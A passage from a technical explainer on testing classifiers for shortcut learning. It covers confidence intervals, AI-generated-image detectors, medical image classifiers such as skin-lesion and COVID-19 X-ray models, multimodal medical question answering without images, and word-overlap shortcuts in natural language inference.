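[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval, unlike the simpler p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), works near 0% and 100%, where the rates for a default class tend to be. If a classifier gets 0 of 200 pictures right, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.9%. A small sample can still be enough to answer some questions. If Ojha and colleagues had tested only 100 latent-diffusion pictures and the detector had caught 3, the interval would be 1.0% to 8.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

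Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 real photographs of similar subjects for *WildAIGC-Bench*. A detector called B-Free caught 218 of the 600 fakes, or 36.3% (95% confidence interval 32.6% to 40.3%), and wrongly flagged 20 of the 638 photographs, or 3.1% (2.0% to 4.8%).

The second interval is probably too narrow. The formula assumes that the pictures are independent, but the 638 photographs come from only 89 web pages, and photographs on the same page tend to be alike. One remedy is to draw 89 pages at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the rate on their photographs. Repeating this a thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the rates gives a more realistic interval. No interval calculated this way accounts for how the detector would perform on images from a generator missing from the test.

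Perturbation tests need a different formula, because the same pictures appear before and after the change. Suppose a classifier labels 180 of 200 pictures correctly at first. After the change it gets 12 of these wrong, but it gets 4 of the others right, so the accuracy falls by 4 points. If b pictures become wrong and c become right, the approximate 95% interval for the fall is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

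Here this gives an interval of 0.1 to 7.9 points. Treating the two results as separate samples would give −2.4 to 10.4 points, which includes zero, so the engineer might wrongly dismiss the effect. Testing many classes creates the opposite risk of false positives. Among 1,000 classes with no real effect, about 50 would have a 95% interval that excludes zero.

### A lost cue or a misplaced threshold

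A detector may also miss fakes because its threshold is too high. It gives each picture a score and labels the picture "fake" if the score is above a fixed value, usually a probability of 0.5. If a new generator leaves weaker traces, its fakes may score higher than real pictures but still fall below the threshold.

Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* that this happens often. They plotted the scores of a ProGAN-trained detector on three unfamiliar sources of fakes and found that the scores had shifted as a group towards "real". If every fake's score falls by about the same amount, shifting all the scores by one constant corrects the error. They estimate this constant from a small sample of new pictures. If the pictures are labelled, they choose the value that minimises the estimated errors, and if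 not, they look for a boundary between two groups of scores.

*When Semantics Regulate* (Chu, You and colleagues, 2025) describes the same symptom, a sharp drop in accuracy on new kinds of pictures while average precision stays high. Average precision measures how well the scores rank fakes above real pictures, regardless of the threshold. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one gets about the share of fakes in the test.

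Ojha and colleagues had already tested how much a better threshold could help by choosing the best one for each generator using the test labels, which nobody could do in practice. On StyleGAN, a close relative of ProGAN, accuracy rose from 69.24% to 93.11%, so most of the errors came from the threshold. On latent diffusion it rose only from 51.33% to 63.15%, with the detector correctly labelling 74.60% of the fakes but only 51.71% of the real pictures. Yang and colleagues' correction can therefore help when a cue has become weaker, but not when it is missing.

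An engineer can report AUROC next to the per-class accuracies to tell whether a detector misses fakes because it looks only for a cue that they lack or because its threshold is badly set. In the first case, a fake without the cue gets the same score as a real picture, so AUROC on such fakes is about 50% and no threshold helps. A high AUROC with few detected fakes suggests a badly set threshold.

Ojha and colleagues addressed this problem by using features that were not trained to detect fakes. They took a pretrained CLIP network, left its weights unchanged, and gave each test picture the label of the most similar pictures in the ProGAN training set. Using the nine most similar pictures, this method caught 90.2% of the latent-diffusion fakes and labelled 92.4% of the real pictures correctly, but it caught only 48.8% of the guided-diffusion fakes.

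### A cue for "real"

In *Stay-Positive*, Rajan and Lee (2025) found that detectors learn cues for real pictures, which can be shortcuts. Many detectors train on photographs from the LSUN collection. Its creators compressed the photographs with WEBP, a format for web images, and then saved them as PNG files, so the file type does not reveal the compression. The fakes in the training data had no WEBP traces.

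Rajan and Lee trained one detector with LSUN photographs and another without. They tested both on 500 real pictures and 500 fakes, compressing only the fakes. This is an insertion test, with the second detector as the clean comparison. The more they compressed the fakes, the worse the first detector became at separating them from real pictures. Leaving out LSUN greatly reduced the problem.

They found the same weakness in a ResNet-50 trained on the same LSUN and ProGAN pictures as the detector that Ojha and colleagues studied. The training procedure differed somewhat, so this suggests, but does not prove, that the earlier detector's default class had some cues and that its rule was strongly but not strictly one-sided.

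Fine detail was probably another such cue, alongside compression. A detector trained on latent-diffusion fakes had trouble detecting images from FLUX, a newer generator from the same family. Both generators use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. Rajan and Lee passed 3,000 photographs through each autoencoder and measured how strongly the rebuilt photographs activated the detector's features that count towards "real". Those rebuilt by FLUX's autoencoder often activated these features more strongly. FLUX reproduces fine detail better, so the detector had probably learned to treat such detail as a sign of a real photograph.

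Picture content may be another cue of this kind. In *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP-based detectors still group pictures by what they show after being trained to detect fakes, and make more errors where this grouping is strong. Chu and colleagues cut the training pictures into patches and shuffled them, which destroys the scene but keeps the fine texture. When they trained the deeper layers of a CLIP network this way, its accuracy on pictures from unfamiliar generators rose from 68% to 84%. Shuffling did not help the other architectures they tried, which got worse or failed to learn.

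### Making "real" the default on purpose

Rajan and Lee conclude that a detector should ignore cues for real pictures. In their networks, the features that reach the last layer are never negative, so a feature counts towards "fake" if its weight is positive and towards "real" if its weight is negative. They freeze the earlier layers, retrain the last one, and set every negative weight to zero after each step. Only the last layer's constant term can then favour "real".

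They applied this to two existing detectors, one trained on pictures generated from captions and the other on photographs rebuilt by an autoencoder. The table gives average precision before and after.

| Fakes in the test | Caption-trained, before | Caption-trained, after | Rebuilt-photo, before | Rebuilt-photo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 57.25% | 99.33% | 80.64% | 90.50% |
| aMUSEd | 89.18% | 99.80% | 87.20% | 98.11% |
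| Photographs with 50% of pixels inpainted | 6.13% | 97.48% | 49.69% | 99.66% |

The last row has 300 inpainted photographs and 6,000 real ones, so a random ranking would score about 4.8%. The first detector scored barely higher. The untouched part of each inpainted photograph still contained the cues that the detector used for "real", and these outweighed the traces of inpainting.

The method does not remove shortcuts for "fake". Enlarging a real photograph still made the retrained detector more likely to call it fake. The GAN version's accuracy on two test sets fell from nearly 100% to 86.75% because the real pictures in them came from video games and contained patterns the detector had learned to associate with fakes.

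An earlier layer can also turn a cue for "real" into one for "fake" by responding when the cue is absent. A feature that is active only when WEBP traces are missing has a positive weight, and the retraining does not remove it. This may be why the retrained detector remained more sensitive to compression than one that was never trained on LSUN.

### Making "fake" the default

*SimLBR* argues instead that a detector should learn a tight boundary around real pictures and label everything outside it "fake", because real photographs change more slowly than generators do. *Beyond Artifacts* (2025) similarly trains a network to separate real pictures from slightly altered reconstructions of them.

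SimLBR works on features from DINOv3, a large image network whose weights stay fixed. For each training example labelled "fake", it blends the features of a real picture with those of a fake one:

blend = α × real features + (1 − α) × fake features,

where α is a random number between 0.5 and 0.8. Every example of "fake" is therefore at least half real. A small classifier then learns to accept only the unblended features as "real". If α came too close to 1, the two classes would be almost identical and training would fail.

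The hardest test was Chameleon, a collection of fakes that people had mistaken for real pictures. The table compares SimLBR with AIDE, an earlier detector, and with the same DINOv3 classifier trained without blending.

| Fakes in training | Detector | Fakes labelled "fake" | Real labelled "real" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | AIDE | 5.04% | 98.46% | 58.37% |
| ProGAN | Without blending | 7.24% | 99.03% | 59.65% |
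| ProGAN | SimLBR | 75.80% | 90.74% | 84.33% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | AIDE | 20.33% | 94.38% | 62.60% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Without blending | 89.03% | 86.86% | 87.79% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SimLBR | 92.96% | 80.06% | 85.57% |

With ProGAN as the training source, blending greatly improved the results. Without it, even a classifier with good features labelled nearly everything "real". With Stable Diffusion as the source, most of the performance came from the features alone. Adding blending raised accuracy on fakes by 4 points but lowered it on real pictures by 7, and overall accuracy fell. Blending also helped little with DINOv2, the older version of the feature network. Trained on ProGAN, that version caught 0.64% of Chameleon's fakes without blending and 4.13% with it.

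SimLBR also does well on standard benchmarks. On GenImage it averaged 94.54%, against 86.88% for AIDE. On another benchmark AIDE averaged higher, 92.77% against 88.40%, but SimLBR was the only detector that stayed above 75% on every generator. A method trained only on real pictures performed much worse, because good fakes often lie inside the region that real pictures occupy.

*Stay-Positive* and SimLBR were not tested against each other, and they suit different tasks. In *Stay-Positive*, Rajan and Lee want to recognise pictures from a known family of generators, so the absence of that family's traces is a legitimate reason to answer "no", just as the absence of green was for the tiny network that looked for green pixels. SimLBR is meant to catch pictures from any generator, and no list of known traces can be enough for that.

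The choice of default also affects who is harmed by the detector's errors. A detector that defaults to "real" misses fakes from new generators, while one that defaults to "fake" may flag unusual but genuine photographs, as happened with about one in five real pictures in the last row of the table. SimLBR assumes that real pictures stay much the same and leaves other conditions to future work. Anyone using it should therefore test it on real pictures from new sources, such as screenshots, scans and the latest phone cameras.

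### Unseen generators in 2026

Detectors in 2026 still do much worse on unfamiliar fakes. On the hardest part of the *REALIS* (2026) collection, the average score of ready-made detectors fell from 0.72 to 0.54, which is close to chance. Even detectors trained on other parts of the collection missed many pictures from several of the hardest generators at the usual threshold.

Accuracy also varies widely between image generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that B-Free was 98.9% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 92.9% on Nano Banana Pro and 72.1% on GPT-Image-2. Across twelve ready-made and retrained detectors, accuracy on GPT-Image-2 ranged from 48.6% to 76.4%. These averages do not show whether the errors were on real or fake images.

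WildAIGC-Bench reports accuracy separately for real and fake images. The table shows five of its 24 detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two per-class accuracies.

| Detector | AI pictures flagged | Photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGC | 15.50% | 14.58% | 50.46% |
| DRCT | 29.67% | 14.11% | 57.78% |
| FakeVLM | 66.50% | 49.53% | 58.49% |
| B-Free | 36.33% | 3.13% | 66.60% |
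| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.00% | 1.57% | 79.22% |

DRCT and FakeVLM have almost the same balanced accuracy, but DRCT misses 70% of the AI pictures, while FakeVLM flags half of the genuine photographs as AI. PGC labels about 85% of each class "real", so its answer gives almost no information about whether a picture is AI-generated. The ten detectors that rely on visual traces flagged on average 27.62% of the AI pictures and 11.60% of the photographs. As in 2023, their errors were mostly AI pictures labelled "real", but the pattern was less clear.

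A better threshold would recover only part of this loss, because the AUROC of all ten visual detectors was also 7 to 45 points below their average on other benchmarks. New generators are only one reason for the loss. Many of the pictures are genuine photographs with a small edit, and others have been compressed or screenshotted.

General-purpose models such as Gemini did best as a group, flagging 51.85% of the AI pictures and 5.56% of the photographs. They can use knowledge about the event pictured as well as the pixels. For example, Kimi-K3 correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire.

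The text and layout around a picture can affect whether a detector flags it as fake. For 126 of the AI pictures, Yu and colleagues had both the original post or collage and a crop showing only the picture, so they could test the effect of removing the surroundings. GPT-5.6-sol flagged 61.90% of the originals but only 34.13% of the crops, probably because captions and watermarks had helped it identify the fakes. AIDE flagged 11.90% of the originals and 34.92% of the crops, so the surrounding text and layout seem to have made it miss fakes that it could otherwise detect.

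## Testing medical image classifiers

In medicine, the two per-class accuracies of a diagnostic test are called sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a classifier labels as diseased, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it labels as healthy. The two kinds of error have very different consequences. A skin classifier biased towards "benign" misses cancers, while one biased towards "malignant" leads to needless biopsies for healthy people.

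### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Many photographs in the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin lesion images, include an elliptical coloured patch used for colour calibration. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether a classifier trained on the archive relied on this patch, which appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign pictures (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. More than half of the benign pictures had no patch, so the classifier needed other cues too, unlike the network of Hesse and colleagues, which needed only the patch because they had put one on every benign training picture.

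For the removal test, Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches with an inpainting network that they had adapted to skin using only pictures without patches. They widened the mask over each patch so that no coloured rim remained. For the insertion test, they cut patches out of benign pictures and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded pictures in which the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 of 492. They also ran both tests on a second classifier, which they trained after painting over the patches in the training data. The table shows the share of pictures that each classifier labelled correctly.

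| Test pictures | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with their own patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, patch inserted | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |

For the original classifier, removing the patch lowered accuracy on benign lesions by 21.1 percentage points, and inserting it lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 69.5 points. Part of this difference comes from the 40% probability threshold for labelling a lesion malignant. Patched benign pictures started with probabilities near zero, so for many of them the probability could rise a long way without changing the label. But the probabilities also changed more when the patch was inserted, by 46 points on average, compared with 27 when it was removed. Bacha and George found the same pattern with their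 patched pictures of dogs and ships.

The editing itself explains little of the effect of removing patches. When Nauta and colleagues painted over random ellipses in pictures without patches, the classifier's sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 87.0% and its specificity rose from 53.7% to 55.9%. Removing real patches moved the classifier's predictions towards "malignant" for 99.7% of the benign pictures, whereas random damage would have moved some predictions the other way.

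The insertion effect is harder to interpret, because inserting a patch also caused a 32.7-point drop in the retrained classifier, which had seen no patches in training. The patches had not just hidden something important, since painting skin over the same spots did not cause a similar drop. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the patch was unfamiliar to the retrained classifier. Subtracting its drop from the original classifier's 69.5-point drop leaves about 37 points that training on patches can explain. The full 69.5 points still matter for patients, because the classifier misses the cancer whatever the reason.

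Patches go with benign lesions, and malignant lesions have no comparable cue. However, the classifier did not strictly follow the rule "patch means benign, anything else is malignant", because 78.8% of the benign pictures kept the correct label after their patches were removed. Under that rule, nearly all of them would have become "malignant", as happened in the experiment by Hesse and colleagues. The missing patch also cannot be the main reason the original classifier labelled 46% of the never-patched benign lesions "malignant", since the retrained classifier did so for 41% of them.

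Both classifiers did much better on benign pictures from which a patch had been removed than on those that never had one. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may occur more often beside lesions that are clearly benign. The patched pictures may also share another cue that this test would not have detected, such as the lighting in the clinics that used patches.

The original classifier's specificity was 75.0% on the whole test set, but 99.9% on images with patches and 53.7% on images without them. A clinic that does not use the patches should expect a specificity of 53.7%.

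In a few pictures, one of the control edits, painting over ruler markings, sharply lowered the probability of "malignant". The classifier may also be using rulers as a shortcut, since they are more common beside malignant lesions in this archive.

### Surgical ink

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a convolutional network already approved as a medical device for the European market. They tested it on images of skin marked with gentian violet, a dye surgeons use, and on the same images with the markings cropped out. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, which means it mistook more harmless moles for melanoma.

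This shortcut probably arises because doctors tend to mark lesions they plan to cut out, which would make ink more common beside melanomas in training data. An engineer who suspects the shortcut can test for it by cropping out the ink, which avoids painting over part of the picture. Cropping makes the lesion larger in the resized picture, so the engineer should also crop unmarked pictures in the same way as a control.

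### COVID-19 detectors in a new hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays, using positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single hospital in the United States. They call this arrangement near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the two sources predicts the label perfectly.

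Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the original data, even though both classes in the Spanish data came from the same region. The two classes still had different sources, because the negatives came from one hospital and the positives were collected later from several.

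A network's performance can drop at a new hospital for several reasons, so DeGrave and colleagues tested some explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler networks had the same drop, so network size was not the cause. The original positives came largely from publications, so they might have been more obvious cases. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

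Even if the networks had performed well in a new hospital, they could still have been using shortcuts, because some shortcuts work in both places. Patient position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in data from either source. If more men than women test positive in both hospitals, a network can gain accuracy in both by recognising men.

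DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had at least one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### What editing the X-rays showed

DeGrave and colleagues edited individual X-rays to find out which cues their networks used. X-rays usually carry a laterality marker, a letter showing which side of the body is which, and its style differed between the two sources. They swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in positive ones. As a control, they made 1,000 changes with random patches of the same size.

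The table gives the change in the log odds of COVID-19, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. The last column follows from the published p-values, which equal (r + 1)/(n + 1) when r of n random changes have a larger effect than the real one.

| Edit | Change in log odds | Random changes with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive picture gets the negative picture's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
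| Negative picture gets the positive picture's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative picture moved to the top | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

An increase of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to raise a probability of one in a million to about 50%. Damage to the picture is a poor explanation, because very few random patches had as large an effect. But each row describes a single edited picture, so the table shows that the networks could react very strongly to a marker, not how often a marker decided the diagnosis. To measure that, an engineer would have to swap markers in hundreds of pictures and count how many the network assigns to each class.

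Swapping the markers, like swapping the backgrounds in the bird pictures, cannot show whether the networks had learned to detect both marker styles or only one. The engineer could test this by erasing all the markers and then adding each style separately to images from both classes.

The evidence that the classifiers used image borders is weaker because nobody edited the borders alone. Attribution maps often highlighted the edges and corners. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and it often changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the transformed X-rays the new label, so the transformation must have changed cues they used. But it also altered the markers and the lungs, so the borders may have contributed little.

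### Contrast and sharpness

Erasing every marker and border would still leave differences in contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its software. These cues run through the lungs themselves, so no mask can separate them from signs of disease. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for them in COVID-19 datasets with networks they call shortcut detectives. Their procedure has four steps:

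1. Divide 46,894 X-rays without any abnormal finding into two equal groups at random.
2. Change the sharpness of one group and train a network to tell the groups apart. Neither group shows disease, so sharpness is the only useful cue. Train another network in the same way for contrast.
3. Check each network on COVID-19 data in which positives and negatives come from the same hospitals and period. It should fail to separate the classes there, but succeed after the experimenter changes the sharpness or contrast of one class.
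4. Apply the network to other COVID-19 datasets. If it can separate positives from negatives, the classes differ in that cue.

The third step is both a negative and a positive control. The table shows the AUROC of the two detectives, where 50% means that the cue does not separate the classes. It also shows how well two ordinary COVID-19 classifiers did. One was trained on data from Henry Ford Health, the hospital group used in the third step, and the other on COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists put together.

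| Dataset | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective | Classifier trained on COVIDx | Classifier trained on Henry Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Ford | 56% | 48% | not reported | 78% |
| COVIDx | 84% | 81% | 100% | not reported |
| University of Wisconsin | 50% | 53% | 60% | 77% |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 47% | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 45% | 53% | 57% | 75% |

The COVIDx classifier had a perfect score on its own test data but was barely better than guessing on outside data. The Henry Ford classifier scored much lower on its own data but maintained its performance on all three outside datasets. Comparing only the internal scores would have favored the classifier that generalized worse.

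The study examined a dataset, not a classifier. It shows that the COVIDx classifier could have used sharpness and contrast to tell the classes apart. The classifier's failure on other data is consistent with this, but markers or other differences between the sources could also have caused it. A perturbation test would give X-rays of one class the sharpness of the other and count how many of the classifier's labels changed.

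Zhang and colleagues conclude that the last three datasets are free of these shortcuts. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since several of the values differ from 50% by more than chance would explain. But the deviations are about as small as on the Henry Ford data, so any such shortcut is probably weak.

DeGrave and colleagues also used BIMCV for the positive X-rays in their Spanish data, but they took the negatives from another collection. Zhang and colleagues used BIMCV for both classes. The same images can therefore be harmless in one dataset and create a shortcut in another, depending on what the developers combine them with.

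### The frame around the lungs

In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call framing sensitivity, the tendency of a prediction to change when the evidence stays the same but its surroundings change. This definition describes a perturbation test, but they measured the share of an attribution map that lies outside the lungs. They trained networks to classify X-rays as COVID-19, viral pneumonia, other lung opacity or normal, and added a penalty when the map did not resemble an outline of the lungs. For DenseNet-121, the type of network DeGrave and colleagues also used, the share outside the lungs fell from 32.5% to 27.0%.

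The training rewarded the network for producing such maps, so better maps are weak evidence that it relied less on the frame. Rotation was the only perturbation reported, and small rotations changed 11.8% of the ordinary network's labels and 9.8% of the new network's. Rotation moves the lungs along with the rest of the X-ray, so this test does not isolate the effect of the frame. The new training raised accuracy on COVID-19 from 85.0% to 93.4% but lowered it on other lung opacity from 92.6% to 89.8%.

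Balancing the classes may have created a new shortcut. The dataset had only 1,345 pictures of viral pneumonia, and flipped, rotated, brightened and blurred copies brought the number up to 5,000. About 73% of the pictures in that class were therefore altered, compared with none in the normal class. A network could have learned to associate blur or a mirrored heart with viral pneumonia. The data were also split into training and test sets after the copies were added, so versions of the same X-ray could end up in both. Testing on unaltered pictures of new patients would remove both problems.

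*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, a follow-up from August, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), comes closer to a perturbation test. The method blacks out everything except the lungs, then changes the lungs in one of three ways: blurring them to weaken texture, shuffling 16 tiles to disrupt shape, or halving the brightness. Training penalises the network if one of these changes lowers the correct class's score much more than the others do. But every comparison pairs the full original image with an altered image that has no background, so the experiment never measures the effect of removing the background alone, which a test of framing sensitivity needs to do.

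The scores in the follow-up are also hard to interpret. Its text describes a high value as a sign of strong framing sensitivity in one place and as a good result in another, but only the second meaning fits the formula. Both papers print the same confusion matrix for the ordinary DenseNet-121, yet the share of its map inside the lungs is 67.5% in the June paper and 90.4% in the August one. Until someone explains the difference, neither number is a good basis for choosing a classifier. An engineer can test the frame's influence more directly by keeping the lungs unchanged, swapping the surroundings between X-rays of different classes, and counting how many labels change.

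### Sex, age and race in the features

*ShortKit-ML*, a free software package, tests a network's features for attributes such as a patient's sex, which leaves no single mark on an X-ray that an engineer could erase. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) applied 13 of the package's methods to two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, to check whether features from several image networks contained information about sex, age and race.

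Depending on the network, 6 to 8 of the 13 methods detected sex on CheXpert, and 5 or 6 did on MIMIC-CXR. Three of the methods also raised an alarm every time on artificial data that contained no information about the attribute, so these counts overstate how well the methods work. One of the three uses sufficient input subsets, the idea behind the search of Carter and colleagues. Without these three methods, the counts fall to 3 to 5 of 10 on CheXpert and 2 or 3 of 10 on MIMIC-CXR.

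The methods can also miss information in the features. Simple classifiers trained on the features recovered sex very well but did not detect race, although several other methods did. An engineer who used only a simple classifier might wrongly conclude that the features contained no information about race.

Cajas and colleagues point out that a network can encode an attribute without using it to make a diagnosis, so the package is more useful for identifying possible shortcuts than for confirming them.

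### Answering medical questions without the image

Multimodal models accept both text and images, so they can answer medical exam questions that come with an X-ray or a photograph. The simplest removal test leaves out the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on six models, using multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The table shows the accuracy of five models with and without the image. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly in both conditions.

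| Model | JAMA, with / without | NEJM, with / without | NEJM questions that need the image, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% / 82.9% | 80.9% / 67.6% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% / 74.9% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% / 82.7% | 80.9% / 67.0% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% / 78.4% | 75.9% / 66.5% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% / 68.9% | 66.9% / 37.3% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

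GPT-5 lost less than four points on the JAMA questions when the image was missing, but this is not evidence of a shortcut, because clinicians who rated the question sets found that most JAMA questions could be solved from the text. If the written history is enough for a diagnosis, it is an intended cue, and a good doctor would also answer correctly without the image.

For the last column, clinicians chose 175 NEJM questions that they agreed nobody could answer without the image. The text was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Without the image, a model should do no better than guessing, which gives 20% with five options. GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 right without it, or 37.7% (95% confidence interval 30.9% to 45.1%). A rate this far above 20% means that the model used some other cue in the question or its options.

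The model's accuracy rose to 66.3% when it was given the images, so it did use them. The test shows that the model can get part of its score without any medical interpretation of an image, but it does not show how often the model uses the same cue when the image is present.

Gu and colleagues tried to find the cue by changing the answer options. Without the image, shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions that could be chance. Replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions lowered it to 20.0%. With the image, the same replacement raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options become easy to rule out.

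The questions are publicly available, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But a model that had memorised the correct answer should still recognise it among irrelevant options. The drop to 20% suggests that GPT-5 instead relied on the original set of options, perhaps because certain diagnoses often appear together and one of them is usually right.

GPT-4o's 3.4% reflects its frequent refusals to answer without the image rather than poor knowledge. It refused even though the prompt told the models to reply only with an option. A refusal is the better response when the necessary evidence is missing, but an accuracy score counts it as an error. Testers should therefore count refusals separately and give the models a way to decline. When Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", four of the five models chose the original correct answer more often, so they seem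 to have treated "Unknown" as another option to eliminate.

They also ran a conflict test on 40 questions, replacing each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. The models that lost accuracy may have kept the old answer because they recognised the question, or the new images may have been harder to read. Counting how often each model gave the old answer would help separate these explanations, because a model that only found the new images harder to read should also choose other wrong options.

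These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe the systems that hospitals can buy in late 2026. A hospital can repeat the test on a newer model with its own unpublished cases, which the model cannot have memorised. Clinicians should decide from the text alone which cases need the image, before anyone sees the model's answers.

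## Testing text classifiers, safety filters and network-traffic classifiers

An engineer can run perturbation tests on text by changing words instead of pixels. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and one review reads "The plot is slow, but I loved it". The engineer could delete the last four words to see whether the prediction depends on them. Changing "loved" to "hated" reverses the correct label, so the prediction should change. Rewording the review as "The story drags, yet I adored it" keeps the correct label, so the prediction should stay the same.

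The last two tests belong together. A classifier that labels everything "positive" passes every rewording test but gives the wrong answer when an edit makes a positive review negative. A classifier that changes its answer after any edit gets that case right but fails the rewording tests.

Deleting words from a text is more likely to change its correct label than covering part of an image with a grey rectangle. Deleting "not", for example, can reverse a sentence's meaning, so someone has to decide the correct label again after each edit. Deleting words also produces unnatural sentences, which may itself change the classifier's output, so the engineer needs a control that deletes the same number of other words.

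### Word overlap in language inference

Much of the early work on text shortcuts used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if it does, "contradiction" if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. The simplest removal test deletes the premise, which should make the task impossible. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 54.3% right on MNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset where guessing gives about 33%. The best-known cue is negation words such as "not" and "never", which the people who wrote MNLI's contradictions often used.

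McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons: Diagnosing Syntactic Heuristics in Natural Language Inference*, looked for a cue in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually "entailment". They counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data that fit this rule and 261 that break it.

The HANS test contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. In half of them, the premise entails the hypothesis. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. The table shows the results for BERT, which had an accuracy of 84% on MNLI.

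| What the hypothesis repeats | Example without entailment | Entailed pairs correct | Non-entailed pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Consecutive words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

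The average over all six groups is about 55%, which looks like guessing. Three older types of network got only 1% to 11% of the non-entailed pairs right. Online workers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed ones, so neither class was much harder than the other.

HANS works like an insertion test because it puts overlapping words, the cue for "entailment", into pairs of the other class. The networks' answers therefore show that they follow the cue, but not whether "entailment" is their default class. Finding the default would require pairs with no overlapping words or other known cues.

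The training data seem to be the main cause. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to MNLI, about 8% of its original size, BERT scored 100% on every part of the test. However, it did not always generalize to new sentence types. In one experiment, the added pairs included non-entailed passive sentences but no entailed ones, and BERT then got every entailed passive wrong. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the added pairs.

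### Later results on HANS

Later models still show the imbalance after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two language models on a small part of MNLI. Both scored 92% to 93% on MNLI. On HANS, Llama 3.1 8B got 99.9% of the entailed pairs right but only 39.2% of the non-entailed pairs, and Qwen 2.5 7B got 99.2% and 45.1%.

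Results can also vary between runs of the same training procedure, so one trained network is not enough to judge a method. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT averaged 9.5% on the non-entailed pairs with words in any order, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over three runs.

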